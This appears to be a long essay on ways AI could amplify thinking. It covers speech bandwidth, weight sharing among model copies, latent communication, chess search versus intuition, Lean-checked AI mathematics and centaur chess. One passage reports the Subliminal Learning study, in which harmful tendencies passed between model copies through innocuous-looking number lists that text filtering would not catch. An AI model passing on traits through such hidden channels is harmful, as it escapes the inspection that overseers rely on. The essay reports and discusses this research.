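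Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's rule would give the 30 percent rise if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster. Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use it. Some of the extra code may also have been worth less than their earlier code.

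*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up science enormously, but accepts that extra researchers get in each other's way and that easy discoveries run out. On its model, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take at least 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, and it expects AI copies to supply far more than that. It also argues that slow experiments need not delay every field, because mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever.

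## Is sharing thoughts directly better than talking?

When copies of a model work as a team, they mostly communicate in words, as people do. Explaining takes time, and the listener may misunderstand. A mind that could share its thoughts directly would avoid both problems, but the gain would depend on how much the words leave out.

### How much speech carries

One bit of information is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and five bits are enough to choose among 32. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages. Some languages pack more into each syllable, but their speakers talk more slowly. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organisation CNRS, gives a range of five to eight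 bits per syllable. To carry 39 bits a second, a language with five bits per syllable needs about eight syllables a second, and one with eight bits needs about five.

Real conversation may carry less. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how surprising each word in a set of recorded English conversations would be to someone who had heard the previous half minute. They got only about 13 bits a second, because context makes words easier to guess. "Protein" is a rare word, for example, but it is easy to guess in a sentence about how healthy fish is. The estimate depends on how well the model guesses. Gestures also help people guess, which would make the true figure lower, while wandering attention would make it higher.

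A conversation can achieve a lot while conveying only a few bits of information. Two colleagues who have worked together for years can settle a whole morning's plan with "same as Tuesday", because both already know the rest.

People may also be unable to think much faster than they talk. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and memorising. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that this rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. In typing, the choice of key counts but how hard the typist presses it does not. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

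Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the 10-bit figure, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026). They object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. Their objection leaves the limit in place for a surgeon planning an operation. If the limit is real, a cable between two human brains would help less than it sounds, because the receiving brain could not deliberate any faster.

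Besides saving time, a direct link could reveal connections that two people would not think to discuss. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine joining the minds of an economist and a physicist. Suppose something in economics resembles something in physics, but only a person with deep knowledge of both would notice. The physicist could explain her half, but neither of them knows it is worth explaining. If their memories were joined, the economist could stumble on the connection as easily as he does on connections within his own field.

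This is a better argument than bandwidth, because talking faster would not solve the problem. But joining two brains is a distant prospect. Sotala and Valpola estimate that it would take at least millions of connections, since 200 to 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a single brain. The implant they describe had 96 electrodes. A language model gets part of the benefit without any link, because it is trained on both economics and physics, but it still has to identify the resemblance.

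### Pooling what copies have learned

The best-known argument that digital minds can do better than talking comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, starts from the fact that a digital model runs identically on any suitable computer. But a brain's knowledge is tied to the brain that learned it and is lost when that brain dies, unless a younger brain has learned to imitate what the older one did. He calls education "a slow and painful process".

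Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn through their weights. In an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton describes a thousand copies that each read a different part of the internet. Each copy works out, for every one of its weights, whether a small increase or decrease would have made it better at predicting what it has just read. The copies then exchange these proposed changes and all make the average change:

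new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here, Δ₁ is the change that the first copy proposes, and n is the number of copies. Because the copies started with the same weights and made the same change, they remain identical, and each has learned something from all the material. They then repeat the process with the next batch. Developers already train large models in roughly this way, on thousands of chips at once, and Hinton thinks this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

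The abstract of Hinton's June 2025 talk, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, says this method makes digital minds "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they share.

The gap looks even larger when measured by raw size. A trillion 16-bit weights add up to 16 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at 39 bits a second would take a person about 13,000 years, whereas a network connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them in about 27 minutes.

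But most of those bits are not new knowledge. Everything a copy learns from a batch of text comes from that text, so its proposed change can't hold more information about the text than the text itself does. Bergey and DeDeo estimate that a word of conversation carries about four bits. A copy that reads a million words of conversation therefore receives about four million bits, but its change to the weights takes up 16 trillion, about four million times as many.

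Engineers have found the same redundancy in practice. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) cut the amount of data that copies exchange during training by a factor of 270 to 600 without making the trained models less accurate. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The resulting language model performed as well as one whose copies exchanged updates at every step, with 500 times less communication.

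A weaker version of Hinton's claim still holds after this correction. Speaking a million words at the pace of those conversations would take about 85 hours. If a thousand copies each read a million words, a person would have to listen day and night for almost ten years to hear it all, while the copies could pool what they had learned in one exchange. This advantage comes from reading in parallel and combining the results, and has little to do with the enormous size of the weights.

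Averaging can dilute a rare but important lesson. Suppose one copy in a thousand finds an unusual fraud in a company's invoices. Its proposed change counts for only a thousandth of the average, so the copies may learn little from it. Developers can make larger updates or train on the case repeatedly, but first someone has to realise that it matters. Bostrom's billion synchronised copies would need a more selective method than plain averaging.

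A column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), argues that Hinton misleads the public about present systems, because chatbots do nearly all their learning before release and their weights stay fixed in use. It adds that data on one server might push a weight up while data on another pushes it down.

The first complaint is right about most products. A company can collect conversations and train its next model on them, but that takes weeks or months. The second complaint is weak, because training routinely averages conflicting changes.

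### Several streams with one memory

Copies could also share a memory while they work, without changing their weights. Sotala's 2017 paper gives an example based on LIDA, a computer model of the mind inspired by research on human attention. In each cycle, LIDA builds a picture of the current situation, and many small programs compete to draw attention to different parts of the picture. One group wins, the whole system receives what that group picked out, and LIDA takes a single action.

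Sotala changes the last step. Suppose a machine takes on the question about Saudi Arabia and oil cuts that one forecaster answered by feel. One group of programs points to the country's finances, and another to world demand for oil. In the ordinary model, one of them would lose. In Sotala's version, every group that gets enough support starts a stream of thought with its own workspace, and the streams investigate at the same time. Each writes what it learns to a shared long-term memory, so an association one stream discovers is immediately available to the others. A supervising stream gives more resources to the lines of inquiry that are going well.

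Teams of human forecasters do something similar, and sharing information makes them more accurate. But each member has to read much of the same background, and they can exchange ideas only as fast as they can write and read. Sotala thinks a machine without those limits might gain more from sharing. He offers the example as an illustration of one way a machine could work.

Experiments with language models have since tested versions of the idea. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov and colleagues (2025) ran several instances of one model on the same problem. Each instance normally keeps its own store of internal states, the intermediate results it computes for each word. Here all the instances shared one store, so each could see what the others were writing, word by word, as they wrote it.

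Without extra training, and with only an instruction to work together, the instances often divided up a problem, changed plan when one approach failed, and pointed out each other's mistakes. They also sometimes duplicated work without noticing. On maths problems, two instances did better than one when the researchers tightly limited the number of steps each could take. Two instances do roughly twice the computing at every step, so using them makes sense for a customer in a hurry but not for one with a small budget.

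*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to start separate threads of reasoning and combine their results. It was tested on a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. When every thread had the same length limit, the parallel model solved 83.4 percent of the puzzles, and a model that reasoned in a single thread solved 60 percent. When both could use about 20,000 words and word-pieces in total, the parallel model solved 80.1 percent and the single-thread model 66.6 percent.

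The second comparison matters more, because it lets both models write the same amount. The parallel model still did better, presumably because each thread had a short, clean context instead of a long record of failed attempts. But the puzzle suits this method unusually well, because a player can try many combinations separately and easily see when one works. A will is harder to divide, since a gift in one clause changes what is left for the others.

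### Passing on internal states instead of words

Instances of a model that share a data store still write to it in words. In latent communication, a model passes its internal states to another model instead of a message.

Sharing thoughts directly is attractive because a model's internal state can hold far more information than a word. If a model chooses each word from a vocabulary of 128,000 words and word-pieces, one choice can carry at most 17 bits. The internal state behind that choice might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Nearly all of this is lost when the model picks a word. For example, a model whose internal state represents two readings of an ambiguous contract may write down only one of them.

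*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested direct sharing between pairs of different models. For each pair, the researchers trained a small network to translate the first model's stored states into a form the second could use and merge them with the second model's own. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, direct sharing was about 8.5 to 10.5 percent more accurate than a single model and about 3 to 5 percent more accurate than having the first model write a text message for the second. It was also about twice as fast as text, because the first model did not have to write anything.

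*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) used no extra training. All the agents in a team were instances of the same model, with roles such as planner and critic. Each agent reasoned by feeding its internal states back into itself, without turning them into words, and then passed its whole store of these states to the next agent. Only the last agent wrote an answer. On nine tests of maths, science, general knowledge and programming, this method, called LatentMAS, was up to 14.6 percent more accurate than the baselines, which included single models and teams that used text. The LatentMAS teams wrote 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) and finished about four times as fast.

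These gains are real, but sharing thousands of times more information per word makes a team only a few percent more accurate than text does, so text was probably already passing on most of what mattered for these tests. Speed is the more convincing benefit. The evidence comes mainly from small models on questions with short, definite answers, so it doesn't show what would happen in months of work on a bridge or a drug.

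Sharing internal states saves time but makes mistakes harder to trace, a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. A manager can read the messages between two agents and find where one misunderstood an order, but if they exchange internal states, she has only columns of numbers. A hospital or bank might reasonably give up some speed to keep a record that its staff can check.

### Whether the formats have to match

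Bostrom argued that direct memory transfer would require standardised formats, and weight sharing shows why. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same skill but store it in different places, so averaging their weights may produce a network that lacks the skill.

A 2025 experiment supports him. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything but numbers, and trained another copy of the same original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before this training.

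The effect failed when the two models came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carried traces of the first model's weights rather than a preference any model could learn from them. Probably only a model with almost the same weights would change in the same direction when trained on them. The preference also did not pass on when the researchers put the lists into a model's context window without training it.

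Identical copies therefore have a channel that other minds lack, and it can carry things nobody intended to send. In the same study, a model that had learned to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency through lists of numbers, so checking the training text for bad advice would not have revealed the problem.

*Cache-to-Cache* shows that Bostrom's condition is less strict than it sounds, because different models could share states once the researchers had trained a translator between them. But each pair needed its own translator. A group of 20 different models has 190 pairs, so it would need 380 translators for every model to both send and receive. The models can already communicate in English, which people can read too.

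### What talking still does well

Most AI agents in use still communicate in text, and their weights stay fixed. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a 2025 standard, lets agents from different companies exchange messages, files and structured data. It is designed to keep each agent's memory and internal workings private, which companies want when the other agent belongs to a competitor.

Text can also support large-scale communication. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a July evaluation.

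The speed of direct sharing can be a disadvantage when a group is still looking for an answer. Suppose ten volunteers are searching for a lost child and one thinks he saw a red coat in the wood. If all ten hear at once, they may all go to the wood and leave the river unchecked. Copies of a model already tend to make the same mistakes, and sharing early can remove the few differences they have.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated agents that searched for solutions to a hard problem and could copy neighbours who were doing better. Agents with many connections improved faster at first, but those with fewer connections found better solutions in the long run because different groups kept trying different things for longer.

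Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate between language models could also lower their accuracy, because a model often dropped a right answer after reading another's wrong argument. Sharing thoughts directly would not necessarily help, and might make the wrong argument harder to resist. It seems better for copies to work separately at first and compare results later, although the best time to start sharing depends on the task.

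People have also tried thinking together in large groups. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. They discussed ideas on a public message board, and young experts recommended moves. One of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, did much to organise the analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Late in the game, one of Krush's recommendations did not appear on the site in time, and many participants blamed the defeat on the move the voters chose.

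In 2025, Magnus Carlsen played a single team of more than 143,000 people on Chess.com, in a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The team forced a draw after 32 moves. A club player rated 1,500 could expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against an opponent rated 2,850, so the team did far better than most of its members could have done alone.

Neither game shows how much of this came from discussion. The teams had a day for each move, included some very strong players, and could have had help from chess programs, although the 2025 rules banned them. Still, the games show how little a useful message may need to contain. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes around five bits, which ordinary speech conveys in less than a fifth of a second.

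Those few bits are valuable because the other players can test the suggested move on a board. An experienced nurse who says that an infant "looks wrong" also uses very few bits, but a new colleague can't check her judgement by looking at the same child. Direct sharing would probably add most in cases like hers, but the experiments so far have mostly used maths problems and multiple-choice questions.

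## Combining intuition with fast calculation: the evidence from chess programs

A chess player can test a move by imagining the replies. Chess programs do this on an enormous scale, and the best of them also have something like a grandmaster's intuition for which positions are promising. Researchers can switch off either ability and measure how many Elo rating points the program loses, which nobody can do with a surgeon or a fire officer. The loss from switching off calculation shows how much a mind gains from having it built in.

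### How a program chooses a move

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, this tree of possible moves contains 1,225 positions after one move by each side and about 1.8 billion after three moves by each side. No computer can follow it to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores each position it reaches there.

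For decades, people wrote the scoring rule. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it worked in Stockfish, a free program that won a leading computer championship in 2016. Stockfish measured features of the position such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results:

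score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

If a knight counts 3 and a pawn counts 1, a player who is a knight up and two pawns down is 1 point ahead before the other features are added. The sum is misleading halfway through an exchange of queens, so Stockfish played out any pending captures before calculating it.

The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose move A leads to a score of +5 or −4, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +1 or +2. The opponent would answer A with the reply that gives −4, so the program plays B.

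The program can also skip most of the tree. Once it has found that B guarantees at least +1, it can reject A as soon as it finds one reply that gives −4, without checking the others. If it always tried the best move first, it would need to score only about 86,000 of those 1.8 billion positions, but if it always tried the worst move first, it would save almost nothing. A good guess about where to look can therefore reduce the calculation thousands of times over, and recognition gives human players such guesses.

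### Far fewer positions, better chosen

A grandmaster usually considers fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to about 200 million a second, or 36 billion if it spent three minutes on a move. It won the six-game match by one point. In all but one or two of the games, Kasparov's judgement made up for the computer's ability to examine several hundred million times as many positions.

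AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, combined intuition with fast calculation in a new way. Silver and colleagues gave it only the rules of chess, and it learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network assigns each legal move a probability, based on how promising the move looks, and estimates how the game will end.

The network guides the search. In each simulation, AlphaZero follows a line of moves into the tree, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that it has not yet tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and AlphaZero uses the result to update the average evaluation of every move along the line. It therefore spends more and more of its simulations on good lines and very few on most bad ones.

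Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72, for a score of 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

The comparison slightly favors AlphaZero, because its large neural network does far more arithmetic to evaluate a position than Stockfish does by adding up features. Chess programmers also objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute for every move. But in a longer match of 1,000 games that DeepMind published in 2018, played under conditions closer to a real tournament, AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost 6.

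Stockfish's developers have since replaced the hand-written scoring rule with a small, fast neural network. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the older programs had come to be limited by the chess knowledge of the people who wrote such rules. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list that puts Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, at 3444. Yet Leela has beaten Stockfish in several recent online tournaments. Stockfish relies more on calculation and Leela more on judgement, and neither mix has proved clearly better.

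### Human players with no time to calculate

Blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, removes most of the time for calculation but leaves recognition almost unaffected. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) reasoned that if fast recognition explains most of the difference between strong and weak players, the best players at normal speed should also be the best at blitz. In three sets of tournament records, blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings, although the players had less than 5 percent of the usual time.

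This finding is about the order of the players, not how well they played. If everyone were 300 points weaker at blitz, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Blitz players also still calculate a little, especially when a piece is under attack.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined the quality of Kasparov's play when he faced about half a dozen grandmasters at once, which left him little time to look ahead on each board. They called the decline slight and took it as evidence that strong play depends mostly on recognition. But he lost about 100 rating points, enough to take him from first in the world to about tenth. Against an opponent of his usual strength, he would have scored 36 points in 100 games instead of 50.

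The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters in slow, rapid and blindfold games. The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones, which suggests that the extra time to calculate mattered. Playing blindfold made little further difference, although a later analysis of newer games found a difference. Chabris and Hearst concluded that search matters more than earlier accounts had claimed. Gobet (2003) replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that the same data support his theory, in which recognition guides the search and better players also look further ahead.

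Van Harreveld and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, tested whether strong players depend more on recognition than weak ones do. If they did, their advantage should hold up when players have less time to think. Instead, in both online games and world championship matches, rating differences predicted results less well as time limits became tighter. One possible reason is that weak players blunder at any speed, so blundering under time pressure worsens strong players' play more.

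These studies suggest that recognition accounts for most of the difference between a master and a club player, while calculation adds perhaps a hundred rating points or more for top players. Studies of humans cannot remove calculation completely, but a program can play without it.

### Programs that play by intuition alone

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to play chess without search. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which gave about 15 billion examples. The network, a transformer like those in language models, learned to predict these estimates. It rates every legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without considering the opponent's replies.

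On the chess site Lichess, the program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, so the program did not achieve this rating by remembering games.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest several reasons: people often resign lost games, while programs play on; the two groups of players rarely meet; and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When its five best moves all seemed certain to win, the network could not tell which one would finish the game, so the researchers let Stockfish confirm that the position was won and choose among them.

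Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such programs. Online blitz ratings are well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games against people, who would then have time to calculate.

In their own experiments, intuition failed more often as the forced checkmate got longer. They tested the strongest search-free network, which comes from the Leela project, and it solved 99.9 percent of positions with mate in one move, 92.6 percent with mate in three and 58 percent with mate in five. At each turn it had to find a mating move without calculating ahead.

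They also trained a copy of this network on chess puzzles alone. Its score on a large set of puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its playing strength fell by about 260 Elo points. Most positions in a real game have no brilliant winning move, so a player who expects one everywhere will do badly.

A chess network's "intuition" may include a little calculation, as a blitz player's does, even when the network chooses a move in a single pass without explicit search. Researchers who examined Leela's networks found signs that they had learned to look ahead, including information about moves several turns later. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned habits can override this look-ahead. In some puzzles, the network's middle layers find the winning move and its last layers replace it with a safer one.

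The network's intuition also began as calculation. Stockfish would have needed about 24 years on a single processor to produce the training examples for Ruoss and colleagues. Training compressed that work into a network that can judge a new position at once, much as years of slow analysis give a human player quick judgement. The compression lost some of Stockfish's playing strength. The version of Stockfish that rated the moves, spending only a twentieth of a second on each, was still 412 Elo points stronger than the network, which could expect to score only about nine points in a hundred games against it.

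### What search adds to the same judgement

The clearest test is to have the same network play with and without search. Ruoss and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament between programs, with 400 simulations a move when search was on. Without search, a network can either play the move it rates most promising or evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move that leads to the best one. Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, rated a newer Leela network on the same scale.

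| Program | Most promising move | Best position after one move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, older network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2374 | 2466 | not rated |

Search raised the older Leela network 440 rating points above its better score without search, so the full program should score about 93 percent against the same network playing on intuition alone. Search left the network's judgement unchanged but applied it to 400 lines of play instead of once to each move.

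This is the strongest evidence in favour of built-in calculation, and it also suggests why the calculation needs to be built in. A grandmaster can judge perhaps 100 positions before making a move, while AlphaZero could judge nearly five million in the one minute it had. A person who consults a program on a screen can read its conclusion but cannot apply her own intuition during the search at that rate.

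Better intuition also makes the combined program stronger. When Monroe and colleagues put the Chessformer network into the full Leela program, it gained more than 100 Elo points over the version with an older kind of network. By comparison, fourteen months of work on Stockfish had gained about 46 points under similar conditions.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., 2024) measured intuition and search separately and together. The researchers trained a language model on records of games until it could choose moves, evaluate them and predict the next position. On its own, the model had an estimated rating of 2923. A search without the model's judgement, which tried 100 lines of play and finished each with random moves, was rated 805. Combining the model with a search of 100 simulations raised its rating to 2988, and 2,000 simulations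 raised it to 3209.

So a small search could not replace good judgement at all, and 20 times as many simulations raised the model's rating by only 221 points, or about 50 per doubling. The ratings are estimates, and the model with search would be too slow for the time limits the rating scale is based on. The pattern of shrinking returns is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

Poor judgement of positions also limits what search can do. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search strengthened both a small trained network and scoring rules written by a language model, but the network with search still scored less than 1 percent against Stockfish. Deep Blue needed to search billions of positions a move, using scoring rules that experts had worked on for years, to narrowly beat Kasparov.

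Intuition and calculation can therefore partly replace each other. Enough calculation allowed Deep Blue to match a champion who had better judgement, and enough training lets a network play strong chess without calculating ahead. But all the top-rated programs use both.

Chess is unusually well suited to combining intuition with fast calculation. The rules are exact, so a program can work out exactly which position follows any move and look as far ahead as time allows without losing accuracy. Each game also ends in a definite result, so a network can learn from the results of millions of games. The fire commander at the highway sign, by contrast, could not be sure that a real rescue would go as he imagined, and imagining a million rescues would have repeated any mistake in his understanding of how a harness works.

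### Language models with calculators and code

Programming and mathematics have exact rules too, and language models now have tools for both. The model writes a request, such as a sum or a short program, and other software runs it and puts the result into the model's context window. Calculation and judgement are less closely joined here than in AlphaZero's search, because the model has to stop, write a request and read the result before continuing.

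OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o4-mini model scored 92.7 percent without tools on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 99.5 percent when it could write and run code. The error rate fell from about one question in 14 to one in 200. OpenAI warned against comparing the second score with those of models without tools.

The competition suits code well. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that can't find an elegant solution can often write a program to try all the possibilities. The test also has only 30 questions, and the model was already getting nearly all of them right.

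The gain from fast calculation is likely to be smaller when the difficulty lies in deciding what to calculate. A model that has to total 300 invoices can write a line of code that adds them correctly. But if it has mistaken a refund for a charge, the total will still be wrong, just as a deep chess search with a bad scoring rule leads to a bad position.

When *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* appeared in April 2026, language models that reason in words still lacked a strong player's judgement in chess. The paper's researchers knew of none that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. The model that Schultz and colleagues trained played far better because it was trained only on games, but it could not hold a conversation.

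### Proof checkers

Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check, resembles the rules of chess more than a calculator does. A small core program tests whether each step follows from the basic axioms and results already proved. Authors mark gaps with the word "sorry", and Lean flags the proof as incomplete.

A language model can use Lean, a proof checker, as it writes. When a step fails, Lean's error shows where the proof broke and what remains to prove, and the model tries something else. Lean also identifies the correct answer, which the experiments with many copies could not do reliably, so one valid proof is enough, however many attempts fail.

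Lean gives less guidance than a chess program's search. Search can indicate that an unfinished line looks promising, but Lean confirms only that the steps so far are valid. Those steps may still lead nowhere, so the model has to judge which ones are worth pursuing.

Without such a check, someone has to read the proof. When an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems in February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that it was hard to tell without expert review whether the answers were correct.

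By August, OpenAI was using Lean at the end of the process. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that a version of its Astra model produced on ten long-standing open problems. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), the model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean checked the arguments after the model had found them, so these results don't show how much Lean helped in the search.

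In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying the proof took another 17.

A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of the company's most expensive chatbot service.

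Lean has checked about 42 percent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group has one main result, more than 200 main results have no formal proof. An OpenAI representative told the website Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

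The difference mattered within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more manuscripts. Lean would reject a sign error that breaks an argument, but a tired human reader might miss it in a long paper. OpenAI found the error in its own review, and outside mathematicians have had little time to look for others. The independent panel that advised the company on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

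Lean checks that a formal proof establishes the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that this is the theorem mathematicians care about. If the translation adds an assumption, the proof can be valid while the original question remains open. Lean's check also doesn't show whether a result is new or interesting, or explain why it is true in a way that helps with the next problem.

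Judging whether a proof is new has already caused trouble. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. A Lean check would have passed those proofs, since they were presumably correct, but only someone who knew the literature would have noticed that they were old.

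## Can an expert with a machine keep up with the machine alone?

A person can use a program for fast calculation and decide what to do with its answer. Chess players have tested such human-machine teams, often called centaurs, since the 1980s, when good club players could still beat many programs.

### A person who only chooses

The German mathematician Ingo Althöfer doubted that he could write a champion chess program, so he tried to add planning to existing ones. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes a team of "three brains", made up of two ordinary chess computers and Althöfer himself. Each computer proposed a move, and he chose between them. If they agreed, he had to play that move. Against eight club players, the team won 7 games and lost 13.

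He repeated the experiment with better programs for the next twelve years. Whittington (1996), in *AEGON news 2*, lists the results up to 1995, with a rating for the team based on its games:

| Year | Ratings of the two programs | Games | Rating of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | 20 | 1720 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | 20 | 2100 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | 8 | 2250 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | 25 | 2500 |
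| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | 6 | 2400 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | 6 | 2550 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | 8 | 2525 |

The team did better than its stronger program every time, by 75 to 300 rating points. Althöfer's own rating stayed at about 1900 to 1950, so by the 1990s he was improving the play of programs that would usually have beaten him. The programs agreed on about 60 percent of moves, so he made only about 16 choices between two options in a 40-move game.

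In *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support*, Althöfer gives two reasons why this worked. People can plan, which the programs of the time could not, but the programs rarely made the careless mistakes that people make. By choosing only from their moves, he could follow a plan with almost no risk of blundering. He could also suit the play to the opponent, steering people into complicated positions and computers into quiet ones. Many people asked why he had not allowed himself to overrule the programs. He found the restriction a relief, because he stopped looking for moves of his own and concentrated on the plan.

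The ratings are rough, because luck can easily shift a result over eight games by about 100 points either way. Althöfer also did all the choosing himself, so nobody knows whether another amateur would have done as well. Still, he went on to beat two grandmasters. In 1996, he defeated Gennady Timoshchenko 4.5–3.5 by choosing between one program's two best moves. A year later, he chose from two programs' lists of moves and beat Artur Yusupov, then Germany's top player, 5–3 in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. He hoped to challenge the world champion in 1999, but he could not find another opponent.

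### Grandmasters and amateurs with computers

Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which top players compete with computer assistance, in León, Spain, in June 1998. He and Veselin Topalov played six games, each using a computer that could analyse positions and search records of past games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. They won two games each and drew the other two, The Independent reported. Kasparov later wrote that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before the match, and that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in tactics.

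The following year, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 under similar rules. The Independent noted that Anand was completely comfortable with computers, unlike Karpov. Anand was also 18 years younger and probably the stronger player by then, so we can't tell from the match how much his skill with the computer contributed.

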